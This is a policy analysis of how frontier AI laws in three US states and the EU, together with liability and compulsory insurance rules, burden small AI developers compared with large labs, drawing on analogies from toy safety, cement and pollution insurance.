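Legislators sometimes notice that a rule is hard on small producers and correct it. After companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many of them for lead paint, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. It lowered the limits on lead and required companies to have independent laboratories test children's products, with no general exemption for small producers.

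Testing costs depend mostly on the number of designs, not the number of toys. A hypothetical $500 test adds half a cent to the cost of each plastic car in a run of 100,000, but $5 to the cost of each wooden train in a run of 100. Craft producers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for relief. Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law, got permission from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces it, to test in its own laboratories. The law allows this for in-house labs that are protected from company pressure, but a carpenter without a lab could not use the provision.

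The commission postponed much of the testing requirement in 2009 and extended the delay several times. In 2011 Congress created an exemption for firms with no more than $1 million in annual revenue from consumer products. It applied to any product of which a firm made no more than 7,500 units a year. These firms still had to meet the safety limits, but they could skip some outside tests, though not those for lead paint or for small parts that a child might choke on. The exemption gave producers near the revenue or production cap a reason not to exceed it.

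The number of toy makers that closed before the relief arrived is uncertain, and most accounts come from producers who were campaigning for it. The case does show that legislators can keep a safety standard while exempting small firms from the costly proof that they meet it, and can still require that proof for the most serious dangers. An AI law could similarly exempt small developers from most audits but still require one for models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

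### What carries over to AI

The industry cases differ in the kind of cost, in the relief for small firms and in how long the effects lasted.

| Case | Main cost | Relief for small firms | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and website vendors | Legal risk for the vendors' customers | Limited exemption from record-keeping | Overall effect gone by the end of 2018, but not in advertising |
| GDPR and apps | Mostly fixed work for each app or developer, plus lost advertising revenue | Limited exemption from record-keeping | Entry still low in 2020 |
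| Clean Air Act and cement | One-time certification of new plants | No exemption for new plants | Entry low through the 1990s |
| Toy safety | Fixed test for each design | Exemption from some tests from 2011 | Regulators delayed much of the testing until relief arrived |

None of these laws began with anything like the $500 million revenue threshold in Illinois, so the harm to small app and toy makers is a poor guide to how the Illinois audit will affect startups. That harm is more relevant to rules that cover everyone or use thresholds based on capability alone.

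The GDPR's effect on apps probably lasted longer than its effect on web vendors because dropping a vendor is easier to reverse than abandoning an app. A website can restore a vendor by adding a few lines of code, and many did so when no fines followed. A developer who abandons an app may have moved on to other work by the time the risk turns out to be small. In 2020, Google's store was still gaining only about 60,000 new apps a quarter, compared with 200,000 before the law. An AI startup that closes would be even harder to bring back, because its staff and computing contracts would go elsewhere.

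Frontier AI resembles cement more than apps in how expensive it is to enter. Ryan's estimates imply that a large cement plant cost about $350 million, so certification at $5 million to $10 million added 1.4 to 2.9 percent. An AI rule would have to cost roughly $20 million to $40 million per model to add the same proportion to a $1.5 billion training run, far more than the illustrative $580,000 audit. Small open-weight developers and university groups have budgets closer to an app maker's.

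Cement plants also last for decades, so a firm that built one before 1990 avoided the new certification for a long time. A leading AI model can fall behind in months, and the lab then has to train another. If each new model needs an audit, incumbents have to keep paying too, which gives them much less protection than the cement firms had. The comparison with cement would be closer if a law exempted existing models or approved labs permanently.

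## What current AI laws cost and whom they exempt

The main laws on advanced AI models in the United States and Europe are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. The three state laws place nearly all their costs on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also apply to much smaller developers, and hardly distinguish them from large ones. Most startups never train a large model, so the rules they face are those on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and lending.

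### The three state laws

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two states largely copied it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. If a rented AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. A developer that has never attempted a training run of that size has no duties under the law.

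A developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A model card, the description developers usually publish anyway, is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

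The expensive duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework on ten subjects, including the cybersecurity of unreleased models and the dangers of using their own AI internally, and review it every year. They must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

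New York first chose different thresholds. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also counted some distilled models, which developers train on the output of a larger model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces these thresholds with California's two and has no clause on distillation. It takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and exempts academic research at New York universities. It also requires large developers to register every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

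The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and adds the yearly audit. The duty starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test the model, so the audit might cost less than the illustrative $580,000, which assumed some testing.

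The penalties are small for companies of this size. All three states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which Anthropic takes in every seven minutes. New York had originally allowed $10 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In New York and Illinois, the clauses that set these fines apply only to large frontier developers, so they set no fine for a startup that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations and fails to publish its required report.

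New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), a group that includes most AI startups.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU starts at a threshold a thousand times lower. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model that can generate text, images or video is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. That much computation costs about $140,000 at the rental price above. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* lists the guidelines' eight example models, which have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. Their training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations, so even models this small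 can exceed the threshold.

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, or about $14 million of computing, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It must also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties but from none of the systemic-risk duties.

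Neither threshold depends on revenue. A company with 30 employees and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the same formal duties as Google, although the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

Startups that adapt someone else's model mostly avoid the duties of a model's provider. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that a company takes on those duties only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out that number and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about $4.6 million of computing, which is far more than most startups spend on fine-tuning.

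| Law | Basic threshold | Higher threshold | Extra duties above the higher threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue as well | Safety framework, risk summaries | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue as well | As in California, plus registration and fees | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue as well | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
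| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ operations | Risk testing and mitigation, security, incident reports | August 2025 |

### What compliance costs

When California debated SB 53, legislators had estimates of its cost to the state but none of its cost to developers. The floor analysis, *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), estimated the emergency office's expenses in the low millions of dollars a year. The technology department might need hundreds of thousands a year to review the law's definitions, and the justice department might need at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff.

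Californian taxpayers bear those costs, but New York and Illinois charge theirs to the large developers. If a state's office cost $3 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000. Neither text specifies what the "pro rata" shares are proportional to. Equal shares would be a fixed cost that weighs most on a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million, whereas shares based on revenue would not.

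Such a company, if covered by all three state laws, might hire ten compliance staff at $460,000 each (roughly what AVERI budgets per person), buy a $580,000 audit, and pay $500,000 each to New York and Illinois. The total would be about $6.2 million a year, or 1.2 percent of its revenue. The same amount would be less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue. It would add about 4 percent to the cost of a $140 million training run and 0.4 percent to that of a $1.5 billion run.

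The real cost of the duties may well be lower, because large labs already did much of the work. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing. Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audit begins. A company that reached the frontier later would have to do all of this work from scratch, so the duties would probably add more to its costs than to an incumbent's. But it would face those costs only after its yearly sales had reached $500 million.

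The most detailed official estimates concern a different part of the EU AI Act, the requirements for high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, and AI inside products such as lifts and toys. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it assumed that an average high-risk system cost about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost.

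*Study to support an impact assessment of regulatory requirements for artificial intelligence in Europe* (2021), by Andrea Renda and colleagues, estimated that the requirements would cost about €29,000 for the same €170,000 system if the company would otherwise have done none of the work. The study broke the requirements into tasks, estimated how long each would take and multiplied by the cost of labour. The Commission reached a lower figure, probably by assuming that companies would do part of the work anyway.

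Renda and colleagues separately estimated that a company without a quality management system, the written procedures by which it controls its products, would need €193,000 to €330,000 to create one. That is 19 to 33 percent of annual revenue for a startup with €1 million in sales, and about 0.1 to 0.2 percent for a company with €150 million. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, cites Commission impact assessments for a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. That figure may come from this estimate. But a company pays for its procedures once and can use them for several products, so the cost per product is that high only for a company that sells one.

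None of the 2021 estimates covers general-purpose models, because the EU added duties for those models later. Small developers most need the missing estimates. If documenting a model took one employee three months at a cost of $40,000, it would add 29 percent to the cost of a $140,000 training run but only 0.3 percent to that of a $14 million one.

### The 17 percent and $344,000 figures

Opponents of state AI laws often cite two other numbers. An opinion piece in Fortune reported that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems, and that PerceptIn, a self-driving startup, spent more than $344,000 on compliance per deployment project. The piece presented both as evidence of what America's "patchwork" of state laws does to startups.

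The 17 percent figure almost certainly comes from Renda and colleagues, since €29,000 is 17 percent of €170,000. It is an estimate of what EU law would cost for high-risk systems, made before the Act was final. It applies to a company that starts with none of the required practices, and it is a share of the system's cost, not the company's revenue. It does not measure the cost of any American law, and a startup whose product is not high-risk would not pay it even in Europe.

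The $344,000 figure comes from the Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article based on its authors' first-hand experience with PerceptIn. It is that one company's average per project. The article gives three examples, and none is American:

- In China, where no rules for such vehicles existed, PerceptIn designed its own tests and spent $300,000 a year on them.
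- A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted $10,000 and 20 working days for this, and spent $200,000 and 400 days.
- In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years on preparation, promotional material and a marketing campaign to win officials' confidence.

Fortune's piece compared the $10,000 budget from the European project with the $344,000 average for all projects, and described the result as the price of American regulation. It also said that PerceptIn had since gone out of business, but gave no evidence that compliance was the reason.

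Both articles also cite a simulation in which a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. If tripling the fixed cost removes 20 percentage points of margin, that cost was already 10 percent of revenue, and the simulation adds another 5 percent in variable compliance costs. Few software startups are likely to spend that much on compliance to begin with. The simulation illustrates how fixed costs work but provides little evidence of how large they are.

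PerceptIn's compliance costs arose mostly because officials had no settled standard, so the company could neither predict the work nor reuse it in the next country. A stricter rule with a clear test might have cost it less.

### Rules on hiring, lending and other uses

Rules on particular uses of AI apply to much smaller companies than the frontier laws do, because they depend on what a product does. Fortune's piece is more convincing about these rules. It describes a hiring tool that needs four years of records and bias testing in California, a separate impact assessment in Colorado, and an independent bias audit in New York City. Each jurisdiction also defines the key terms differently, and a team of three can face the same baseline duties as a company with a thousand employees.

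If legal advice and testing cost $20,000 in each of the three places, a startup with $500,000 in revenue would spend $60,000, or 12 percent of its revenue, on compliance. It could sell in only one place at first, but it would give up most of its potential customers while larger competitors served them all. New York City's law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but a vendor may have to pay for it to win the sale.

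Fortune's piece also cites a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business, but that cost comes from California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements, most of which have little to do with AI models.

The EU has one AI law for all member states, and a recent amendment eases it for smaller companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026. It gives a new class of "small mid-cap" companies the relief that small and medium-sized firms already had. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these companies have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They may use simplified technical documentation, which assessors must accept, and a quality management system proportionate to their size. They also have lower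 caps on fines. This could help mid-sized companies, which spend the largest share of their wage bills on compliance in Trebbi and colleagues' American data.

The relief applies mainly to high-risk systems. ACT complains that the amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so a small company that trains its own model gets little relief.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to Orrick, a recruitment or credit-scoring system already on the market by December 2027 must comply only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Like the American cement certification, this exemption favours companies already in the market. A hiring tool launched in 2027 could avoid compliance costs that a rival launched in 2028 would have to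 pay. The advantage may not last, because software needs frequent revision, but the exemption gives established vendors a reason to avoid large changes, including improvements.

### How thresholds fail

A fixed compute threshold covers smaller companies over time, because better chips make the same number of operations cheaper. If computing became ten times cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $14 million, which is less than Arcee spent on Trinity Large. Under the state laws, a company like Arcee would then have to publish model reports and report incidents, but the revenue threshold would exempt it from the framework and the audit. The EU has no revenue test, so a company that spent $1.4 million on a run of 10²⁵ operations would face the full duties for systemic risk.

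Better training methods let developers build stronger models with fewer operations, so even frontier models can fall below the compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier.

Anthropic is a frontier developer under the state laws if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold. But the laws require frameworks and release reports only for models above the threshold, which excludes most of the Claude models Kaplan describes. A competitor that had never trained such a model would have no duties under these laws, even with $10 billion in revenue. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders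 cannot reliably tell which models the laws cover.

From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes each year to the definitions in the state's AI law. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. The legislature would still have to pass the changes, because it removed an earlier provision that let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. By contrast, the European Commission can itself amend the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and it can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk.

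Revenue is easier to check than compute, but it measures past sales rather than present capability. By You and Bye's figures, Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. If that rate had grown ninefold during 2024, as it did during 2025, Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have been about $400 million. Under the $500 million test, it would then have counted as a small developer in 2025, although it had raised billions from investors and had some of the world's best models. New York's original test of $100 million in computing costs would probably have covered it.

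The business groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar objection to SB 53. They argued that the law should focus on a model's risk, and pointed to DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. California's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, saying they can miss small companies with influential models and catch large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

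If small companies can build dangerous models, no threshold can spare every small company and still cover every dangerous model. For now, SB 53 favours small companies. According to its preamble, their models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and California may then need further legislation, so startups cannot count on their exemption lasting.

Companies may also stay just below a threshold on purpose. In France, many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and far fewer just above, and estimated that the laws burdened firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. The European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies* calls such a sudden jump in duties a "cliff-edge".

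The $500 million revenue threshold probably will not stop many AI companies from growing. In the example above, crossing it costs $6.2 million a year, and a company whose sales double every year would hardly give up that growth to save 1.2 percent of revenue. Compute thresholds are easier to avoid because developers decide in advance how long to train. A developer that ended a run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.01 × 10²⁵ would avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk and barely weaken its model. The rule could then, in practice, limit how large a model a small lab trains.

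Even a well-placed threshold may not fully protect the companies below it. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens. One possible reason is that customers impose the same duties on them by contract. For example, a hospital that has read Anthropic's audit report might ask a startup for one too. Airia predicts this will happen under Illinois's SB 315, but it sells AI governance software and so benefits if companies believe the prediction. The law does not require customers to do this, and there is little evidence yet of how often they do.

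Where it does happen, startups may pay for documents that do little for safety, the risk that Burnat and Davidson model.

### Sandboxes and phased duties

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. The Digital Omnibus creates one at EU level, with priority for startups, small firms and small mid-caps, and also allows more testing in real conditions outside sandboxes. A sandbox could help most with the problem PerceptIn had in Europe, where compliance work took 20 times as long as planned. If the regulator and the company agree early what evidence is needed, the company can budget for it.

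The company must still meet the full requirements when it leaves the sandbox, so its fixed cost remains, and the application and supervision take up additional staff time. ACT welcomes the EU sandbox but cautions that its value depends on entry requirements that officials have not yet fully specified. If only a few dozen companies get places, a sandbox could favour them over other startups.

Legislators can also phase duties in over time. Delay alone doesn't make compliance cheaper, as ACT says of the EU's new deadlines, but it can help if something useful happens in the meantime. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, which would have given the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The legislature later dropped the audit requirement, and Illinois chose 2028 as the start date for its own.

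Latham & Watkins expect few auditors to qualify in Illinois at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires. In a shortage, the largest labs can book auditors early and outbid everyone else. A company that crosses the $500 million threshold in 2028 would have 90 days before its audit duty began and might find the best firms already busy. Europe may face the same problem with high-risk systems, since ACT reports that there are too few official assessment bodies for the work that will arrive by December 2027.

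Phasing in requirements by company size addresses the sudden jump at the threshold more directly. The state laws already have two steps. They require a short report from every frontier developer and a full framework from those with revenue above $500 million. Illinois could add a step by requiring an audit every three years from companies with revenue between $500 million and $2 billion, and every year from those above. Costs would rise more gradually as a company grew, but regulators would learn less about companies that were catching up quickly.

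Other remedies reduce the compliance work itself. The Kennedy School Review article proposes specialist firms that would handle compliance for many startups, spreading the cost of learning the rules. Illinois will let a developer satisfy state law by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one is adopted. The EU's simplified documentation probably helps a small company more than a sandbox place or a later deadline, because it lowers the fixed cost for every eligible company for as long as the rule lasts.

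## Liability and compulsory insurance by size of developer

Liability, unlike an audit, costs a developer money mainly when its models hurt someone, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Liability alone therefore tends to cost a large lab more than a startup. If the law also requires developers to insure against the full harm they might cause, the startup can end up with the heavier burden.

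### Negligence, strict liability and the limit of a firm's assets

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes both rules when the harm could exceed the assets of whoever causes it. A person with $30,000 who does $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, and so has no more reason to fear a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

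Suppose a lab with $100 billion in assets and a startup with $50 million each release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million in both cases. Under strict liability, the lab expects to pay the whole $100 million, because it has enough assets to cover the $10 billion. The startup can lose only its $50 million, so it expects to pay $0.5 million. If its model did cause the harm, $9.95 billion would go uncompensated.

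The startup still faces the larger expected loss as a share of its assets, 1 percent compared with 0.1 percent. But startups often fail anyway, so an added 1 percent chance of losing everything will rarely decide whether investors fund one.

The startup may therefore release models that the lab would hold back. If the model would earn either company $30 million, the lab would lose money on it after expected damages, while the startup would expect to keep $29.5 million.

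The startup also has less reason to be careful. Suppose a safety test costs $0.4 million and halves the chance of harm. It prevents $50 million in expected harm, so the lab runs it. The test would cut the startup's own expected payments by only $0.25 million, so under strict liability the startup skips it. Under negligence, a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the startup might run the test to avoid $0.5 million in expected payments. If the test cost $20 million, the lab would still run it, but the startup would skip it under either rule.

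Shavell proves a general version of this result. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with assets. Firms start taking the right amount of care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. This advantage of negligence depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, as most AI safety work does.

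Large labs can be judgment-proof too. A 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $100 million, but a lab with $100 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of the damages, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Liability deters every developer too little from risking the worst catastrophes, and it deters small developers least.

### When insurance is compulsory

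The startup would never choose to insure against the full $10 billion, because 99.5 percent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. If the law makes both companies buy full cover, each pays $100 million at a fair premium, which equals the claims the insurer expects to pay.

| | Lab with $100 billion | Startup with $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment under strict liability alone | $100 million | $0.5 million |
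| As a share of assets | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fair premium for full cover | $100 million | $100 million |
| As a share of assets | 0.1% | 200% |

The premium leaves the lab's expected costs unchanged. The startup cannot pay it.

In Shavell's analysis, some of this exclusion is desirable. A company that would earn $30 million from a model with $100 million in expected harm should not release it, and the premium makes release unprofitable. But a startup might have a model worth $300 million over several years and still be unable to raise $100 million for the first year's premium. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell accepts that insurance requirements may wrongly keep out some parties with few assets.

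Requiring developers to own enough to pay for the harm themselves would exclude even more of them. Shavell's 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000. An owner who could easily pay a $100,000 premium might not have $2 million in assets. In the AI example, a company would need $10 billion in assets under such a rule, but only $100 million a year to buy insurance.

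Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. An insurer that can see that the startup ran the $0.4 million test can halve the premium, which gives the startup a far stronger incentive to run the test than it had before. Otherwise, the test saves a fully insured company nothing, and in Shavell's model such a company takes no care at all. Without insurance, it would at least have risked losing its own $50 million.

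### What the example omits

In the example, the lab and the startup pose the same risk, which is seldom true. Many harms grow with the number of users. If the danger is bad medical advice and the startup has a thousandth of the lab's users, its expected harm might be $100,000 rather than $100 million, and it could afford to insure. Other harms depend on what the model can do, because one user with a capable enough model might cause a disaster. A startup that cheaply matched a leading model could therefore pose nearly as much risk as the lab. Full compulsory insurance would most burden small companies with powerful models, the companies most likely to challenge the incumbents.

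The example also leaves out legal fees, which a developer has to pay even if it wins. A $3 million defence would use up 6 percent of the startup's assets but 0.003 percent of the lab's. Lovo, an AI voice company sued by voice actors, filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and sells what it owns, less than three weeks before a court was due to hear its motion to dismiss the suit (Whitford, 2026, *Lovo files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in US amid AI voice-cloning lawsuit*). The suit may not have caused the bankruptcy, but the case shows that a startup can fail before a court decides whether it owes anything. On the other hand, lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to sue a company that cannot pay one.

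Investors may worry about lawsuits more than the expected payments would suggest. They can lose everything they put into the company, though the law normally protects their other wealth. A pending suit could make it harder to close a funding round, which a startup that is losing money may need within months, while a lab with large revenue can wait for the verdict.

Finally, large firms can insure themselves. An insurer has to charge more than the expected claims to cover staff, reserve capital and profit. If it charged $1.40 for every dollar of expected claims, full cover in the example would cost $140 million, which is $40 million more than the expected claims. If the law accepted proof of assets in place of a policy, the lab could save most of that $40 million by setting aside its own money to meet a $10 billion loss, but the startup could not set aside that much.

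### Small firms in hazardous industries

If companies with few assets have less to lose from liability, stricter liability might shift dangerous work to small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this shift in industries where workers fall ill years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives a company time to pay out its profits and close before the claims arrive. A large manufacturer can also hand the dangerous stage of production to a small, separate firm, so that a court cannot reach the manufacturer's assets.

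Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in US liability rules in the early 1970s to large shifts in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. The number of small firms rose as the rules made hazardous work more expensive, which is nearly the opposite of what the entrenchment claim predicts.

The increase does not prove that companies were escaping liability, because stricter liability can also attract new firms that can pay damages in full. For example, if expected damages rise faster than output, a small plant may become cheaper to run per unit than a large one.

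Later evidence on pollution supports only part of the argument. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental releases across US states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. It finds that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but there were not necessarily more of them. Small firms in strict-liability states caused a disproportionate share of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine, but the liability rule did not help explain spills of halogenated solvents.

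An AI lab cannot easily hand frontier training to a small company, since a training run costs far more than such a company owns. But it can leave risky uses to others. For example, a lab might choose not to sell a companion chatbot for teenagers and instead sell access to its model to a startup that offers one. Stricter liability could therefore increase the number of small AI companies without producing any new competitor at the frontier.

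Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have assets and can control the company that causes the harm. For an AI startup, that might mean its investors or the lab whose model it uses. They would then have a reason to check the startup's safety measures. They might also refuse to deal with startups in risky fields, which would bring back much of the exclusion that liability alone avoids.

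### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, is probably the best-known AI company to fail after lawsuits over harm. A funding round led by a16z valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Families later sued it, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

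The company's accounts suggest that liability was not the main cause of its bankruptcy. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). Pay and benefits cost another $19.7 million over the same period, according to figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Revenue in its best month was $5.3 million. Even before legal costs, computing and staff cost an average of over $4 million a month more than that. The company said that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

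Still, AI companies can lose money for years if investors keep funding them. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which is small for the industry. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. From October 2025 the company also restricted and then ended open-ended chats for users under 18, which may have reduced its revenue. Liability may therefore have determined when the company failed, even though its running costs were the bigger problem and might have put investors off anyway.

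The failure did little to protect the leading labs from competition. To save money, Character.AI had already stopped developing its own foundation models and started adapting open-weight ones, so it was no longer trying to reach the frontier.

The bankruptcy does show how little a startup may be able to pay. One bidder offered just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Together, the offers are close to the $50 million assumed for the startup in the example. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. A family that won a large award might therefore have to share what was left with many other creditors.

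### What insurers will sell

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers sell the cover, and in 2026 more than 60 property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from their upcoming policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Most existing policies were written before generative AI became common and are generally thought to cover it, so many companies would lose protection only when they renewed.

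A few specialist insurers, including CFC, Munich Re and Beazley, offer AI cover or ask about AI safety before they insure a customer. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI has reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

By these figures, small companies can insure a larger share of what they could lose. A $50 million policy would protect everything the startup in the example owns, while $300 million is about a day and a half of OpenAI's revenue. But the specialist limit is only a maximum, and there is little public evidence on what small AI developers pay for insurance or how often insurers turn them down.

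Neither amount is close to the $10 billion in the example. If legislators required that much cover today, no developer could buy it. A large lab could ask to prove instead that it had the money to pay claims itself, and the regulator might well agree rather than shut it down. A startup could not do the same, so the requirement would in practice ban startups.

CSIS explains the insurers' retreat with a standard list of nine tests for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI fails three of them, because insurers cannot put a limit on the largest loss, estimate how often losses will occur or see how customers use and control their models. Concentration in the AI market makes this worse, because insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. A mandate that removed small developers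 and left everyone using two or three models could therefore make AI harder to insure.

Pollution insurance collapsed in a similar way in the 1980s. Congress passed the Superfund law on contaminated sites in 1980, and by 1983 at least a dozen insurers offered pollution cover. By the end of 1984 only about eight remained worldwide, after the London firms that insured the insurers withdrew. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* reports that most of the eight covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. If AI insurance followed the same pattern, insurers might still cover a startup with a scheduling assistant but drop one with a powerful general-purpose model.

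The exclusions can hurt startups even where no law requires insurance. CSIS points out that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they are insured. A hospital might accept Anthropic's balance sheet instead of a policy but would have no such reason to trust a company with 20 employees. AI vendors also limit their own liability by contract, which leaves more of the risk with the companies that build on their models, many of which are startups.

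### Insurers as safety regulators

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for compulsory insurance to overcome the judgment-proof problem. In his view, a developer should face the full expected cost of harm before it releases a model, even if it could never pay for that harm afterwards. Insurers would also have a reason to demand safety measures, because they would pay the claims.

Drawing on cybersecurity, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can do this for AI safety, but the cyber record is mixed. CSIS supports part of their criticism. It says cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk because they had no reliable way to verify what their customers were doing. But it also says that in practice insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like.

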